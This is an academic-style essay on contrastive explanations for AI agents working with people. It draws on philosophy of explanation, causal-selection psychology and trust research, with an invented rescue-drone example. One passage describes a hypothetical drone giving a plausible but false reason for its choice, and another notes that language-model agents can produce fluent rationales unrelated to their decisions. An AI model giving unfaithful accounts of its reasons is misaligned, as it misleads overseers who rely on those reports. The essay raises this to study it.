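# Contrastive Explanations in Human-Agent Collaboration

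## Agents as teammates and the argument for contrastive explanations

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why this rather than that?" It gives only what made the difference and leaves out whatever would have been true either way. Philosophers have written about such explanations since the 1970s. Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people, have since adopted them as a model for how machines should explain what they do. Miller (2018) recounts in *Contrastive Explanation* that users of the early medical expert system MYCIN could already ask it "Why didn't you do X?" Such questions matter more now that people work alongside AI agents, systems that choose and carry out actions on their own, and have to decide whether to go along with what the agents do.

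In an invented example, a rescue drone is helping to search a valley for a missing walker. The search area includes a river bank and a wood, and the drone flies to the bank first. Its human partner, who coordinates the search from a van and can redirect the drone at any moment, had expected it to start with the wood and asks, "Why are you searching the bank?"

The river will cover the bank within the hour, while the wood can still be searched in the evening. That is a good answer for a partner who wonders why the drone searched the bank rather than the wood. But someone else could ask the same question in the same words and mean something different. A partner who wonders why this drone searched the bank, when a second drone was closer, needs to hear that only this one carries a thermal camera. A partner who would have kept both drones on the ground until the rescue team arrived needs to hear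 that fog is due at four o'clock. All three answers are true, but each helps only the partner whose question it addresses. None of the three would be helped by hearing that both drones have charged batteries, that the wind is light, or that a farmer saw the walker in the valley that morning.

Real drones raise the same problem. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, worked on the interface of a system in which several small drones search autonomously under one person's supervision. A drone flies lower and slower when it detects mist, and switches from searching to tracking when it detects a person. The supervisor can make a new plan, override a decision or take control temporarily, but needs to know why the drone changed its behaviour to do any of this sensibly. In one of their test recordings, a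 drone mistook a ball for a person and began to follow it, which looks just like a rescue from the flight path alone. Adding more explanations did not solve the problem. When they showed simulated missions to 26 students, 83% could not understand or check all the events that happened at the same time.

### Working alongside an agent

In many experiments on AI advice, the system recommends something, such as a price for a used car, the person accepts or rejects it, and the next case comes up. An agent that shares the work, by contrast, keeps acting between questions, and its next action changes what the person should do.

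According to *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004), the parties to joint work must agree, often tacitly, to work together. They must also be able to predict and redirect one another, and maintain their common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share. The paper's examples of failure come from airline cockpits, where highly automated flight systems often left pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. When ice on a wing makes the lift uneven, the automation can compensate correctly without any visible sign. The crew then has no reason to look for a problem, and learns of it only when the system nears its limits and they must take over at a bad moment.

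The person's role also varies. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes oversight, where people watch or instruct the agent, from support, where the agent assists with a human's task, and cooperation, where both act in the same environment. The coordinator in the van has oversight and perhaps half a minute for an answer. A player who shares a kitchen with an agent in a fast cooking game has much less time. Calling the agent a "teammate" is also optimistic. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) cites evidence that human-AI combinations do worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone, and that gains are more likely when people can rely on the AI appropriately.

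What an agent can offer as its reason depends on how it chooses, and four kinds of agent matter here.

- **Planners** take a goal and a description of the available actions, with the conditions and effects of each, and search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.
- **BDI agents** run on explicit beliefs, desires (their goals) and intentions (the plans they have chosen). Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, represents such an agent as a tree in which goals branch into subgoals and actions, with conditions that determine which branches are open.
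- **Agents trained by reinforcement learning** acquire a policy, a mapping from what they observe to what they do, by trial and reward. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, point out that their cooking agent can switch from one subtask to another with no internal representation of why it switched or what else it considered.
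- **Language-model agents** use a large language model to plan, operate tools and report in ordinary language. One example is *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), which turns a single plain-language instruction into a reconnaissance mission for several drones.

If a BDI drone went to the bank because of a rule about rising water, a program can look up that rule, but a language-model drone can produce a fluent sentence about rising water whether or not the water affected its decision.

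### Explanation, fact and foil

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. A why-question puts "why" in front of a yes-or-no question and presupposes that the answer to that question is yes. For example, "Why are you searching the bank?" presupposes that the drone is searching the bank. If it is not, the drone should say so.

The *fact* is what the agent did or concluded. The *foil* is the alternative that did not happen, which the asker compares with the fact. In all three versions of the drone scene, the fact is searching the bank first. The foil is searching the wood first in the first version, sending the other drone in the second, and waiting for the rescue team in the third. A *contrastive question* asks why the fact happened rather than the foil, whether or not the asker states the foil. A *contrastive explanation*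 cites only what made the difference between the two. A *full explanation* gives all the reasons for the fact, with no foil to narrow them.

In one of the cases Winikoff put to participants, a rescue drone hands supplies to a first responder. The full explanation lists seven reasons, including that the drone has a goal of supporting search and rescue, that its battery is not low and that it has received no new requests. The contrastive explanation, with flying towards the depot as the foil, lists only three: the drone is at the responder's location, it is holding the supplies, and it has not yet delivered them.

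A *counterfactual explanation* is similar to a contrastive explanation and easily confused with it. It states what would have had to be different in the situation for the outcome to change. For example, if the river had been steady, the drone would have begun with the wood. Both kinds of explanation mention the rising river, but a contrastive explanation compares what the drone did with something else it might have done, while a counterfactual explanation describes a different situation.

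### Trust and reliance

People who build explanations into agents usually hope that users will trust the agent more or use it better, which are separate goals. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as an attitude: the person expects the agent to help them reach their goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Researchers mostly measure it by questionnaire. *Reliance* is behaviour, meaning whether the person follows the agent's choice or overrides it. Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, since an operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. People can also rely on a system they distrust. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) were openly sceptical of AI, and one complained that "It's terrible at math", but they used it heavily because there was nobody else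 to ask at two in the morning.

Relying on a machine too much or too little can do damage. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills refused to use automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. *Overreliance* means following the agent when it is wrong. *Appropriate reliance* means following it when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, which requires the person to tell the two apart. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance in various ways, and argue that trust ratings are no substitute for measuring it.

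The drone example shows why, using made-up numbers. Over a season, the drone makes fifteen good choices and five bad ones. Its partner follows thirteen of the good choices and overrides four of the bad ones, making seventeen right calls. Then the manufacturer adds a feature that gives a confident reason for every choice. The partner's trust, measured on a five-point questionnaire, rises from 3 to 4.5, and the partner now follows all twenty choices. Judged by the questionnaire alone, the feature would look like a success, even though the partner now makes only fifteen right calls and fails to stop four more bad searches.

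In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with the help of an AI system that used both photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the system had concluded from each source separately. When the two conclusions agreed, people who could see the agreement followed the advice more often, even though the researchers had set the advice to be right 75% of the time whether or not the sources agreed. When the conclusions conflicted, seeing the conflict made no difference to what people decided. The extra information did not help people catch the system's errors.

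### The case for contrastive explanations

The argument that agents should explain themselves contrastively is spread across several literatures, and its parts seldom appear together. This section reconstructs it from claims that different authors defend or assume.

1. People who ask an agent why it did something usually have an alternative in mind.
2. Citing only the difference between what the agent did and that alternative answers their question, and does so more briefly than a full explanation.
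3. The agent can tell which alternative they mean.
4. Answers of this kind improve people's understanding of the agent and make their reliance on it more appropriate.
5. The difference that the agent cites is what really produced its choice.

Therefore, agents that work with people should explain their choices contrastively.

Miller gives the reasoning behind premises 1 and 2. People ask why when something surprises them, and the foil is what they had expected, so it helps reveal what they do not know. The explainer then has to cite only a difference between the fact and the foil, which the philosopher Peter Lipton made a formal condition, and can leave out every cause the two would have shared. The answer can therefore be short, which is very useful to a coordinator with half a minute.

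Premise 3 concerns the machine. Human listeners are good at working out an unspoken foil from cues such as tone and wording, but Miller warns that an agent may have to ask for it or infer it, and that neither is always feasible. A drone that guesses the wrong foil will give a correct answer to the wrong question, telling the coordinator about thermal cameras when they wanted to know about the wood.

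The practical value of contrastive explanations depends on Premise 4, a claim about people that only experiments can settle. Because the conclusion recommends contrastive explanations over the alternatives, they have to work better than both full explanations and no explanation. Raising trust would not be enough, as the twenty searches show. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) states the goal the argument needs, which is to design for appropriate reliance rather than to get people to accept as much as possible.

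Premise 5 requires what researchers call a *faithful* explanation, one that cites what really produced the choice rather than one that merely sounds plausible. Mirsky and colleagues caution that a fluent rationale can make people readier to accept a recommendation without identifying its actual basis. Miller observes that if the aim is to win a person's trust, a convincing explanation may work better than the most likely one. Suppose the drone goes to the river bank only because the bank comes first in its list of search areas, but tells its partner that it went because the river is rising. The partner can see from the van that the river is rising, so he agrees and lets the drone carry on. The next day the water is low and the wood is on fire at one end. The partner expects the drone to put the urgent place first again, but it flies to the bank because the bank is still first in its list.

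## What "why this rather than that" asks

A standard example of a misunderstood why-question is a story about Willie Sutton, who robbed American banks in the 1920s and 1930s. The story is apocryphal, according to the blog post *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena*. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel told it in *Forms of Explanation* (1981). A priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies that he does it because that is where the money is. Gijsbers (2017), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, points out that Sutton has explained why he robs banks rather than other businesses, while the priest wanted to know why he robs banks rather than leading a good life. Sutton's answer is true but useless to the priest, because the money would be in the banks whether Sutton was honest or not.

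Premises 1 and 2 of the case for contrastive explanations generalise from exchanges like this one, but philosophers disagree about what "the difference" is, and some deny that the alternative adds anything to the question.

### The three parts of a why-question

Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, turned the observation into a definition. His example, which he credits to unpublished work by Bengt Hansson, is "Why did Adam eat the apple?" "Because he was hungry" is a good answer for someone who wonders why Adam ate the apple rather than handing it back to Eve, but a bad answer for someone who wonders why he picked the apple rather than another fruit.

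Van Fraassen identifies a why-question with a triple, Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩. P is the *topic*, the statement whose truth the asker wants explained. X is the *contrast class*, a set of alternatives that includes the topic. R is the *relevance relation*, which determines what sort of thing counts as a reason. In the terms used earlier, the topic is the fact and the other members of the contrast class are the foils. A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Anyone who gives this answer is committed to saying that P is true, every other member of X is false, A is true, and A is the right sort of reason. If someone asks why the drone searched the bank rather than the wood when it searched both, the drone should correct the mistake instead of answering.

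The relevance relation is easy to overlook. A father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. This is normally impudent, since the father wanted to hear that they were expecting company. But if they are rewiring the house and the father fears he has caused a short circuit, the son's answer is what he needs. In both cases the foil is the light being off. Similarly, a coordinator who asks why the drone chose the bank rather than the wood wants the drone's reason for the choice, while a technician asking the same question in the workshop may want to know which sensor reading triggered it. An agent can therefore identify the foil correctly and still give the wrong sort of answer, a possibility the five premises omit.

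People with different interests also hold different things constant. Van Fraassen borrows an example from N. R. Hanson, in which a carriage-builder blames a fatal road accident on a defective brake and a town planner blames it on tall shrubbery at the turning. The planner takes the brakes as given and the carriage-builder takes the shrubbery as given, so nobody can simply add the two answers together. (Germund Hesslow later built a general account of how people select causes on this kind of comparison.)

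Van Fraassen then asks what makes an answer good. Hansson had proposed that, given the answer, the topic should be more probable than the average member of the contrast class. But this criterion accepts answers that make no difference to the outcome. Taking vitamin C would count as a good explanation of recovering from a cold, even though nearly everyone recovers without it. Van Fraassen instead judges an answer by whether it shifts the probabilities in the topic's favour relative to the other members of the contrast class.

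Van Fraassen illustrates this with a thousand possible outcomes. Before the answer, the outcome that happened and nine others each have a probability of 0.099, while the remaining 990 share the last 0.01. After the answer, the actual outcome's probability falls to 0.090, and the other 0.91 is spread evenly over the 999 alternatives, giving each about 0.0009. The actual outcome is now slightly less likely than before, but about a hundred times as likely as any alternative. Van Fraassen says he has less confidence in this part of his theory than in the rest. One difficulty is that people who ask why something happened already know that it did, so its probability for them is 1, and he has no general rule for which knowledge to set aside when calculating the probability before the answer.

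### Which history to compare

In van Fraassen's theory, "because" signals only that a reason is of the relevant sort. David Lewis, by contrast, argues in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The history of a car crash includes the icy road, the bald tyre and the drunk driver, but also the building of the road and the birth of the driver's grandmother. Nobody could recite all of it, so people need ways to indicate which part they want. One way is to use "rather than" to request the part of the actual history that would not have belonged to the history of the alternative, had the alternative happened.

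Lewis gives the example of his own trip to Melbourne in 1979. He went there rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University, in Melbourne, invited him. That invitation would presumably have played no part in a visit to Oxford. He also went because he likes places with good friends and plenty of trains, but that would equally have helped cause a visit to any of the other three cities, so it doesn't explain why he went to Melbourne rather than to one of them.

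Lewis argues that when a process is truly random, we can explain an outcome by describing what led up to it, but we can't explain why it happened rather than the alternative, because the same history would have led up to either one. A drone that rates the bank and the wood equally and picks one at random is in roughly this position. It can truthfully tell its partner why both places were worth searching, but any reason it gave for preferring the bank would be made up.

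Lipton (1990), in *Contrastive Explanation*, proposed a different test, the *Difference Condition*. To explain why P rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event from the history of not-Q. This sounds like Lewis's test, but Lewis considers what would have led to the foil if it had happened, while Lipton considers what actually happened in the foil's case, which ended without the foil occurring.

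Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, describes a case where the two tests give different results. Suppose Monash and Oxford had both invited Lewis. The Monash invitation obviously would not explain why he went to Monash rather than to Oxford. It would still pass Lewis's test, because it caused him to go to Monash and would not have caused him to go to Oxford. But it would fail the Difference Condition, because Oxford's invitation is a corresponding event in the foil's actual history.

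Lipton argues that Lewis's account would rule out too much if it compared kinds of cause, so that the test were whether *an invitation* would have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford. If Lewis goes only where someone invites him, an invitation would have been among the causes of any trip to Oxford, even though Oxford never sent one. The Monash invitation would then fail to explain his choice in the original case, though it plainly does.

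An agent could easily have the same problem. Suppose a farmer reports seeing the missing walker near the bank, and a jogger reports seeing the walker near the wood. The coordinator, who took both calls, asks why the drone chose the bank rather than the wood. The drone replies that a farmer saw the walker near the bank, which the coordinator already knew. A program that checked its answers with Lewis's test would still accept this reply, because the farmer's report would not have sent the drone to the wood.

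Lipton also finds that Lewis's test conflicts with Lewis's own view of counterfactuals. The test requires saying what would have been different earlier if Lewis had ended up in Oxford. But Lewis holds elsewhere that, on the standard reading of counterfactuals, the past would have been exactly as it was until a small miracle at the last moment. He would have made all his preparations for Monash and somehow ended up in Oxford. In that case, nobody can tell whether his liking for friends would have been a cause of the trip and the invitation would not.

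The Difference Condition also has gaps, which Lipton himself lists. He has no general rule for which absent event "corresponds" to the cause. For example, Cambridge didn't invite Lewis either, but that doesn't help explain why he didn't go to Oxford. Most real cases contain several differences, and some of them work against each other. The condition also works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, even if there is no second thermometer where the temperature fell or stayed the same.

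Lipton suggests repairing this by imagining that the foil happened while holding fixed whatever the actual histories of fact and foil have in common. If Monash and Oxford both sent invitations, the Monash invitation has a counterpart at Oxford, so it stays fixed and cannot be what made the difference. Lipton does not develop the idea further, but designers can still use it: before an agent cites something in favour of what it did, it should check whether the same was true of the alternative.

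### Whether the alternative adds anything

Dennis Temple objected in 1988 that "why P rather than Q?" only means "why P and not Q?", so one answers it by explaining why P happened and why Q did not. John Carroll later defended the same view. If they are right, premise 2 is doubtful, because every contrastive explanation would contain an explanation of the fact on its own, and adding a foil could never make the answer shorter.

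Lipton replies with an example that Gijsbers (2011) examines closely in *Explanation and determination*. Lipton went to see the play *Jumpers* on a night when *Candide* was also playing. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it may not explain why he saw *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went out at all. If one can answer the contrastive question without answering the plain one, the contrastive question cannot include the plain one.

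Carroll responded that Lipton's preference for contemporary plays does explain why he saw *Jumpers*. This is hard to accept because, as Gijsbers points out, a preference only ranks things. A man may prefer contemporary plays because he hates them slightly less than old ones. His preference would explain why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went to the theatre at all.

Christopher Hitchcock offered opponents of contrastive explanation a better defence. He proposed that explaining why P rather than Q means explaining P on the assumption that one of the two was going to happen. Given that the man was going to see one play or the other, his preference is enough to explain his choice. But this defence is incompatible with Temple's version of the objection. If we may assume that either P or Q was going to happen, an explanation of P already explains why Q did not, so there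 is no second explanation to add. Gijsbers considers this decisive against the claim that contrastive questions are conjunctions, and I don't see how Temple could answer it.

The reply is compatible with a weaker claim, that a contrastive explanation is part of a larger, non-contrastive one. Gijsbers held in 2011 that all explanations are contrastive, but by 2017 he had accepted this weaker claim and thought the two sides could agree. The full explanation of P includes everything that made a difference to P, while the explanation of P rather than Q includes only what made the difference between P and Q. The two sides then differ only over which of these to call an "explanation".

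This is enough for premise 2, since a fragment is shorter than the whole. Gijsbers also argues that "why P rather than Q?" is never harder to answer than "why P′ rather than Q′?", provided that P′ implies P and Q implies Q′. In other words, a less specific fact and a more specific foil both make the question easier to answer. For example, explaining why the drone searched the bank rather than the wood takes less than explaining why it searched the bank rather than doing anything else.

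A contrastive explanation is shorter than a complete one but may still be long. Gijsbers observes that the factors separating a fact from a single foil can also be endless. The drone chose the bank over the wood because the river was rising, and the river was rising because a dam upstream had opened after a week of rain. The drone also chose the bank because the coordinator had told it to put flooding areas first and because no boat was free to search the bank later. Naming the wood as the foil removes the charged battery and the light wind from the answer, but it does not determine how many of the other factors the coordinator needs to hear.

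Lipton gives a reason to prefer a contrastive explanation even when there is time for a complete one. He imagines that his car is belching thick black smoke and that he has a complete list of the conditions that produce it. Many of those conditions also keep the engine running, so if he removes one at random, the car may not start. If he asks instead why his car is smoking when a working car doesn't, the answer will probably identify the part he should repair. A coordinator who wants to correct a drone also needs to know what to change.

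Some philosophers, including Khalifa, a self-described "card-carrying explanatory contrastivist", make the bolder claim that every why-question is contrastive. Paul Humphreys and Peter Markwick object that someone can want to know why a sample of copper burned green without wondering why it didn't burn red. Contrastivists can answer that the person means green rather than any other colour. If the person rejects that too, contrastivists can fall back on "rather than not burning green", which *Some Reduction Theorems on "Why?" Questions* treats as the default whenever nobody has named an alternative. But a contrast between P and not-P excludes nothing, as Gijsbers notes, since one or the other must be true. Asking why P rather than not-P is therefore the same as asking for the full explanation of P.

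None of this shows what people have in mind when they ask an agent why. Ylikoski (2001) set out a contrastive theory of causal explanation in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, and he has since stressed that the theory concerns what an explanation can explain, not what the asker is thinking. Premise 1 is a claim about askers, so it would not follow even if the contrastivists were entirely right about explanation.

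### Comparing two things that both happened

Some contrasts are between incompatible options, such as the drone beginning with the bank or beginning with the wood, but many are not. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, whose classification Miller adopts, distinguish contrasts within an object, between objects and over time. A coordinator may ask why a drone is flying low rather than high, why it is flying low while another drone flies high, or why it is flying low now when it flew high this morning. The high flight is hypothetical in the first question but actual in the other two.

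The choice of comparison also changes the answer. Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why the famine struck India rather than other countries that had the same drought. The answer to the second question may be that the Indian government had failed to store enough food.

Lipton suggests that people bring in a second country, or a second drone, to understand the first because the second case is a "surrogate". Ideally, they would compare the first case with how it would have been if the event had not happened. Nobody can observe that, so they use something similar that they can observe. The surrogate also makes the question more definite, because it holds fixed everything the two cases share, including similarities the asker doesn't know about. Ylikoski likewise treats such comparisons as surrogates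 for a question about something that could have happened but didn't.

Gijsbers analyses them differently, as two questions whose answers rest on the same rule. If the rule is that drones fly low in mist, it explains why the first drone, which is in mist, is low and why the second, which is not, is high. This description is more practical for someone building an agent because it shows what information the agent needs. To compare two flights that took place, the drone needs a record of both, but to compare its choice with one it never made, it must work out how the alternative would have compared. Miller's formal model accordingly defines the two kinds of question separately.

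The standard test case for accounts of contrastive explanation involves paresis. In this literature, paresis is a brain disease that only people with untreated syphilis develop, and most of them never do. Smith has paresis and Jones does not, and someone asks why Smith rather than Jones got it. The answer that Smith had untreated syphilis should count as an explanation if Jones never had syphilis, but not if Jones also had untreated syphilis.

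| Account | Jones never had syphilis | Jones also had untreated syphilis |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the fact, then note that it ruled out the foil | Does not explain | Does not explain |
| Van Fraassen: the answer favours the fact over the foil | Explains | Does not explain |
| Lewis: the cause would not have been a cause of the foil | Explains | Explains |
| Lipton: the foil's actual history lacks a corresponding event | Explains | Does not explain |

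The first row is a model that Lipton draws from Temple's paper. It fails because Smith's illness did nothing to protect Jones. Lewis's test goes wrong in the last column for the same reason it did with the two invitations. Smith's syphilis could never have given Jones paresis, so it passes the test however ill Jones was. In van Fraassen's version, a mother asks why her eldest son, alone among her sons, has paresis, and his untreated syphilis is a good answer. If everyone at his country club has had untreated syphilis, and the question is why he rather than another member developed paresis, van Fraassen holds that there is no answer.

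It is harder to explain why Smith got paresis rather than staying well. Most people with untreated syphilis escape paresis, so Smith was likely to escape it too. Sober argues in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories* that a probabilistic hypothesis cannot explain why one thing happened rather than another if it makes the first no more probable than the second. By that standard, syphilis does not explain why Smith got paresis rather than staying well. Gijsbers thinks it does. The disagreement matters for agents that act on uncertain forecasts, because they will often have to explain outcomes they predicted were unlikely.

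### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a changed situation. It is easy to mistake for a contrastive explanation when there are only two possible outcomes, but the difference becomes clear when there is a third.

Suppose the search area also includes a quarry, which will soon be in shadow. The drone gives each place an urgency score out of ten and flies to the one that scores highest. The scores in this example are invented.

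| Place | Score with the river rising | Score with the river steady |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 9 | 3 |
| Quarry | 6 | 6 |
| Wood | 4 | 4 |

Suppose a search drone flies to a riverbank because the river is rising, and its partner asks why it went there rather than to the wood. The contrastive explanation is that the river will soon cover the bank, while the wood can wait until evening. A third site, the quarry, is irrelevant to this answer. A counterfactual explanation could be that the drone would have gone to the quarry if the river had been steady. This is also true and also cites the river, but it leaves out the wood. A counterfactual in which the drone goes to the wood would need two changes, for instance that the river was steady and that someone had already searched the quarry. The second change has nothing to do with why the drone chose the bank over the wood.

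Without the quarry, the distinction is very hard to see, because "not the bank" and "the wood" are the same outcome. Anything that turns the drone away from the bank sends it to the wood. The rising river explains why the drone chose the bank rather than the wood, and if the river had been steady, the drone would have chosen the wood. Similarly, when a system can only approve or refuse a loan, the foil to a refusal is always an approval.

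A counterfactual explanation starts with a change in the circumstances and works forward to a new outcome, whereas in a contrastive question the asker supplies the other outcome and the explainer works back to what distinguished it from the fact. Lipton thinks a contrastive question involves a backward counterfactual, about what would have been different earlier if the event had not occurred. Such counterfactuals are vague because an event can fail to happen in many ways, and naming a foil makes them more definite by specifying one.

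A partner who confuses the two can plan badly. If he wants the drone to go to the wood, and hears only that a steady river would have changed its choice, he may wait for the water to stop rising and then find that the drone flies to the quarry instead.

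## Why people ask for a contrast

Premise 1 is that people who ask an agent why it did something usually have an alternative in mind. Psychologists came to this idea while studying why people mention so few causes when they explain something. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky ran experiments with a story about a Mr Jones, who dies when a truck hits his car. The story is only a few paragraphs long, but Miller reports that its causal chain has more than 20 events and 30 causes, of which people cite only a few. John Stuart Mill noticed the same habit in the nineteenth century and thought it "capricious", as Hilton (1991) recalls in *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation*.

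Germund Hesslow disagreed that people choose arbitrarily which causes to cite, since they tend to choose the same ones. He thought they were answering a narrower question than the one explicitly asked. "What are being selected are essentially questions," he wrote, and the causes people cite are the ones relevant to the selected question.

### The barn fire

A barn burns down after someone drops a lit cigarette in it. The fire also needed oxygen and dry hay. If any of the three had been missing, the barn would still be standing, yet nearly everyone would blame the cigarette.

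Miller uses this example of Hesslow's to introduce a definition with three parts: an object, a property of that object, and a *reference class* of other objects that lack the property. Here the object is the barn and the property is being on fire. On Hesslow's view, an explanation should account for the difference between the barn and the reference class. To be adequate, it must cite a factor that mattered to the fire in this barn and that is absent from the cases in the reference class.

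Suppose the reference class is the same barn on other days. Oxygen and dry hay meet the first condition but fail the second, because they were there every day. Only the cigarette meets both. Now suppose the comparison is with a neighbour's barn, which survived a dropped cigarette last week because its hay was damp. The cigarette then makes no difference, and the dry hay explains the fire. Even oxygen can explain a fire. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, mentions one in a manufacturing plant that normally had the oxygen pumped out of it. Compared with an ordinary day at that plant, the difference was the oxygen.

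Lipton's Difference Condition is very similar, although Lipton seems not to have known Hesslow's work. Neither says where the comparison comes from. Nothing about the barn determines whether to compare it with the same barn yesterday or with the barn next door.

### Where the comparison comes from

One reason people ask for a contrast is surprise, in which case the foil is what they had expected. The psychologist Fritz Heider thought that people look for explanations to build a stable picture of someone or something, which they can then use for prediction and control. A coordinator who expected the drone at the wood but sees it at the bank learns that their picture of the drone is wrong somewhere. Bertram Malle added that people also have a social motive for asking, which is to change what others believe or do. A coordinator who asks "Why are you searching the bank?" may be objecting, and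 if so, they have a definite alternative in mind.

People also draw the contrast from what normally happens. The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré considered a train that crashes on a bent rail. The train would not have crashed if it had been slower or lighter, but it normally travels at that speed with that load, so people name the bent rail as the cause.

Hilton and Ben Slugoski tested this in 1986 with events that had matching statistics but differed in how normal they were. In one event, Ralph trips over Linda while dancing. He nearly always does so when they dance, he trips over almost every other partner, and almost everyone else who dances with Linda trips over her. Participants concluded that there was something special about both Ralph and Linda. In another event, Sally buys something at a supermarket, as she nearly always does there and elsewhere, and as nearly everyone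 else does there too. Participants concluded that there was nothing special about Sally, the shop or the occasion. Hilton argues that they filled in a comparison the experimenters had left out, which is that most people buy something when they visit a supermarket but do not trip whenever they dance.

"Normal" can also mean "permitted". Miller describes an experiment in which two people each take a pen, only one with permission, leaving none. Participants rated the person without permission as more than three times as strong a cause of the shortage. When breaking the rule led to a good outcome, the difference was slight. People who name "the cause" may therefore be assigning blame.

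A person may expect something other than what normally happens. Suppose the drone usually begins with the wood, but the coordinator has just reported that the river is rising and expects the drone to go to the bank. If it goes to the wood as usual, the coordinator will want to know why it didn't go to the bank. Comparing today with a normal day wouldn't answer that question, because the drone did what it normally does.

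Researchers have more recently studied how people choose among causes when no single comparison guides them. McHugh (2024), in *Causal selection and causal decision theory*, quotes a rule that Icard, Kominsky and Knobe published in 2017 as "abnormal inflation". When an outcome needs two factors, people are more likely to say that one of them caused it if they consider that factor abnormal. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, propose that people imagine likely alternatives close to what actually happened, and pick the factor that varies most closely with the outcome across them. When lightning starts a forest fire, for example, almost every alternative that people would imagine includes oxygen, so whether the forest burns depends on whether lightning strikes.

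This raises a difficulty for premise 1. If people choose causes by imagining many alternatives, their preference for abnormal causes shows that they are making comparisons, but not that they have one particular foil in mind. An agent that needs a single foil to compute its answer relies on people having one in mind.

### Telling people what they don't know

The third source is conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people cooperating in a conversation follow four maxims: say what is true, say as much as is needed and no more, be relevant, and be clear. Hilton applied these to explanation. Someone who asks why has a gap in their knowledge, and a good answer fills the gap without repeating what they already know.

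Slugoski and colleagues tested whether people adjust their explanations to what they think the listener already knows. Participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a fight at school. The report described both George and the circumstances of the fight. Each participant then explained the assault to a second person, who was really one of the researchers. Participants believed that this person knew about George, knew about the circumstances, or knew about neither. In their explanations, they picked out abnormal factors that they thought the listener had not heard about.

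In another of Hilton's experiments, a hammer strikes a watch and the watch breaks. The hammer blow is the obvious explanation. But when participants learned that a factory was routinely testing its watches this way, they rated that explanation as less informative, less relevant and worse overall, though no less true. The blow was now part of the background, and a fault in the glass seemed a better explanation. When participants heard that a factory worker with lung cancer was also a heavy smoker from a family with a history of the disease, they doubted that the factory had caused the cancer. New information can therefore make an explanation seem less likely to be true, or make it less informative and relevant even if people still believe it.

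Cheng and Novick (1991) treat normality and informing the listener as rival accounts of why people call some factors causes and others mere conditions. In a third account they describe, a cause is whatever varies with the effect across the events that the context brings to mind. All three accounts make oxygen a mere condition in the barn example, but they can give different answers for Franklin-Hall's plant. If a worker there already knows that oxygen leaked in and asks why the fire started, the oxygen is still the abnormal factor, but the worker needs to hear about the spark. Likewise, a drone that always cited the most unusual factor would tell the coordinator about the rising river even if the coordinator had reported it.

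### Looking for the unstated foil

Few experiments have tested directly which foil people read into a plain "why?" In one such experiment, reported in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) gave 200 American adults 15 short scenes. In one scene, only Frank wants cooler air, it is hotter outside than inside, and the air conditioning would work better than opening the window. Sally opens the window, and somebody asks why.

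One group of 51 people chose which contrast the asker had in mind, such as why Sally opened the window rather than Frank, why she opened it rather than leaving it shut, or why she opened the window rather than using the air conditioning. Three other groups judged the same alternatives. One said what could happen next, before learning what Sally did. Another said which alternative was closest to what happened, and the last said what could have happened instead. Across all 45 alternatives, the first group's choices correlated at 0.82 with judgments of what could have happened instead, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next.

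The simple account of surprise needs correcting because the event itself changes which alternatives seem plausible. Before anyone moves, Frank seems like the person who might act. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that once Sally has opened the window, people infer that she was hot too or wanted to do Frank a favour, and the air conditioning becomes the most likely foil.

The experiment provides less evidence on whether people have a foil in mind at all. Participants interpreted someone else's question and could choose only contrastive answers, so they couldn't say that the asker simply wanted to know what was going on. Hilton shows, using older experiments on how people explain behaviour, that the options listed can affect what participants choose. When researchers listed combinations of causes among the possible answers, participants chose combinations 61% and 48% of the time in two studies.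 Without a full list, the figures were 35% and 37%. Asking what could have happened instead is also very close to asking for the foil itself, which may account for some of the high correlation.

Small changes in a question's wording can change the comparison people make when they answer it. Ann McGill found that students explaining why they chose chemistry tended to talk about chemistry, while students explaining a roommate's choice tended to talk about the roommate. They seem to have compared chemistry with other subjects when explaining their own choice, and the roommate with other students when explaining the roommate's. When the question became "Why did you in particular choose chemistry?", most of this difference went away.

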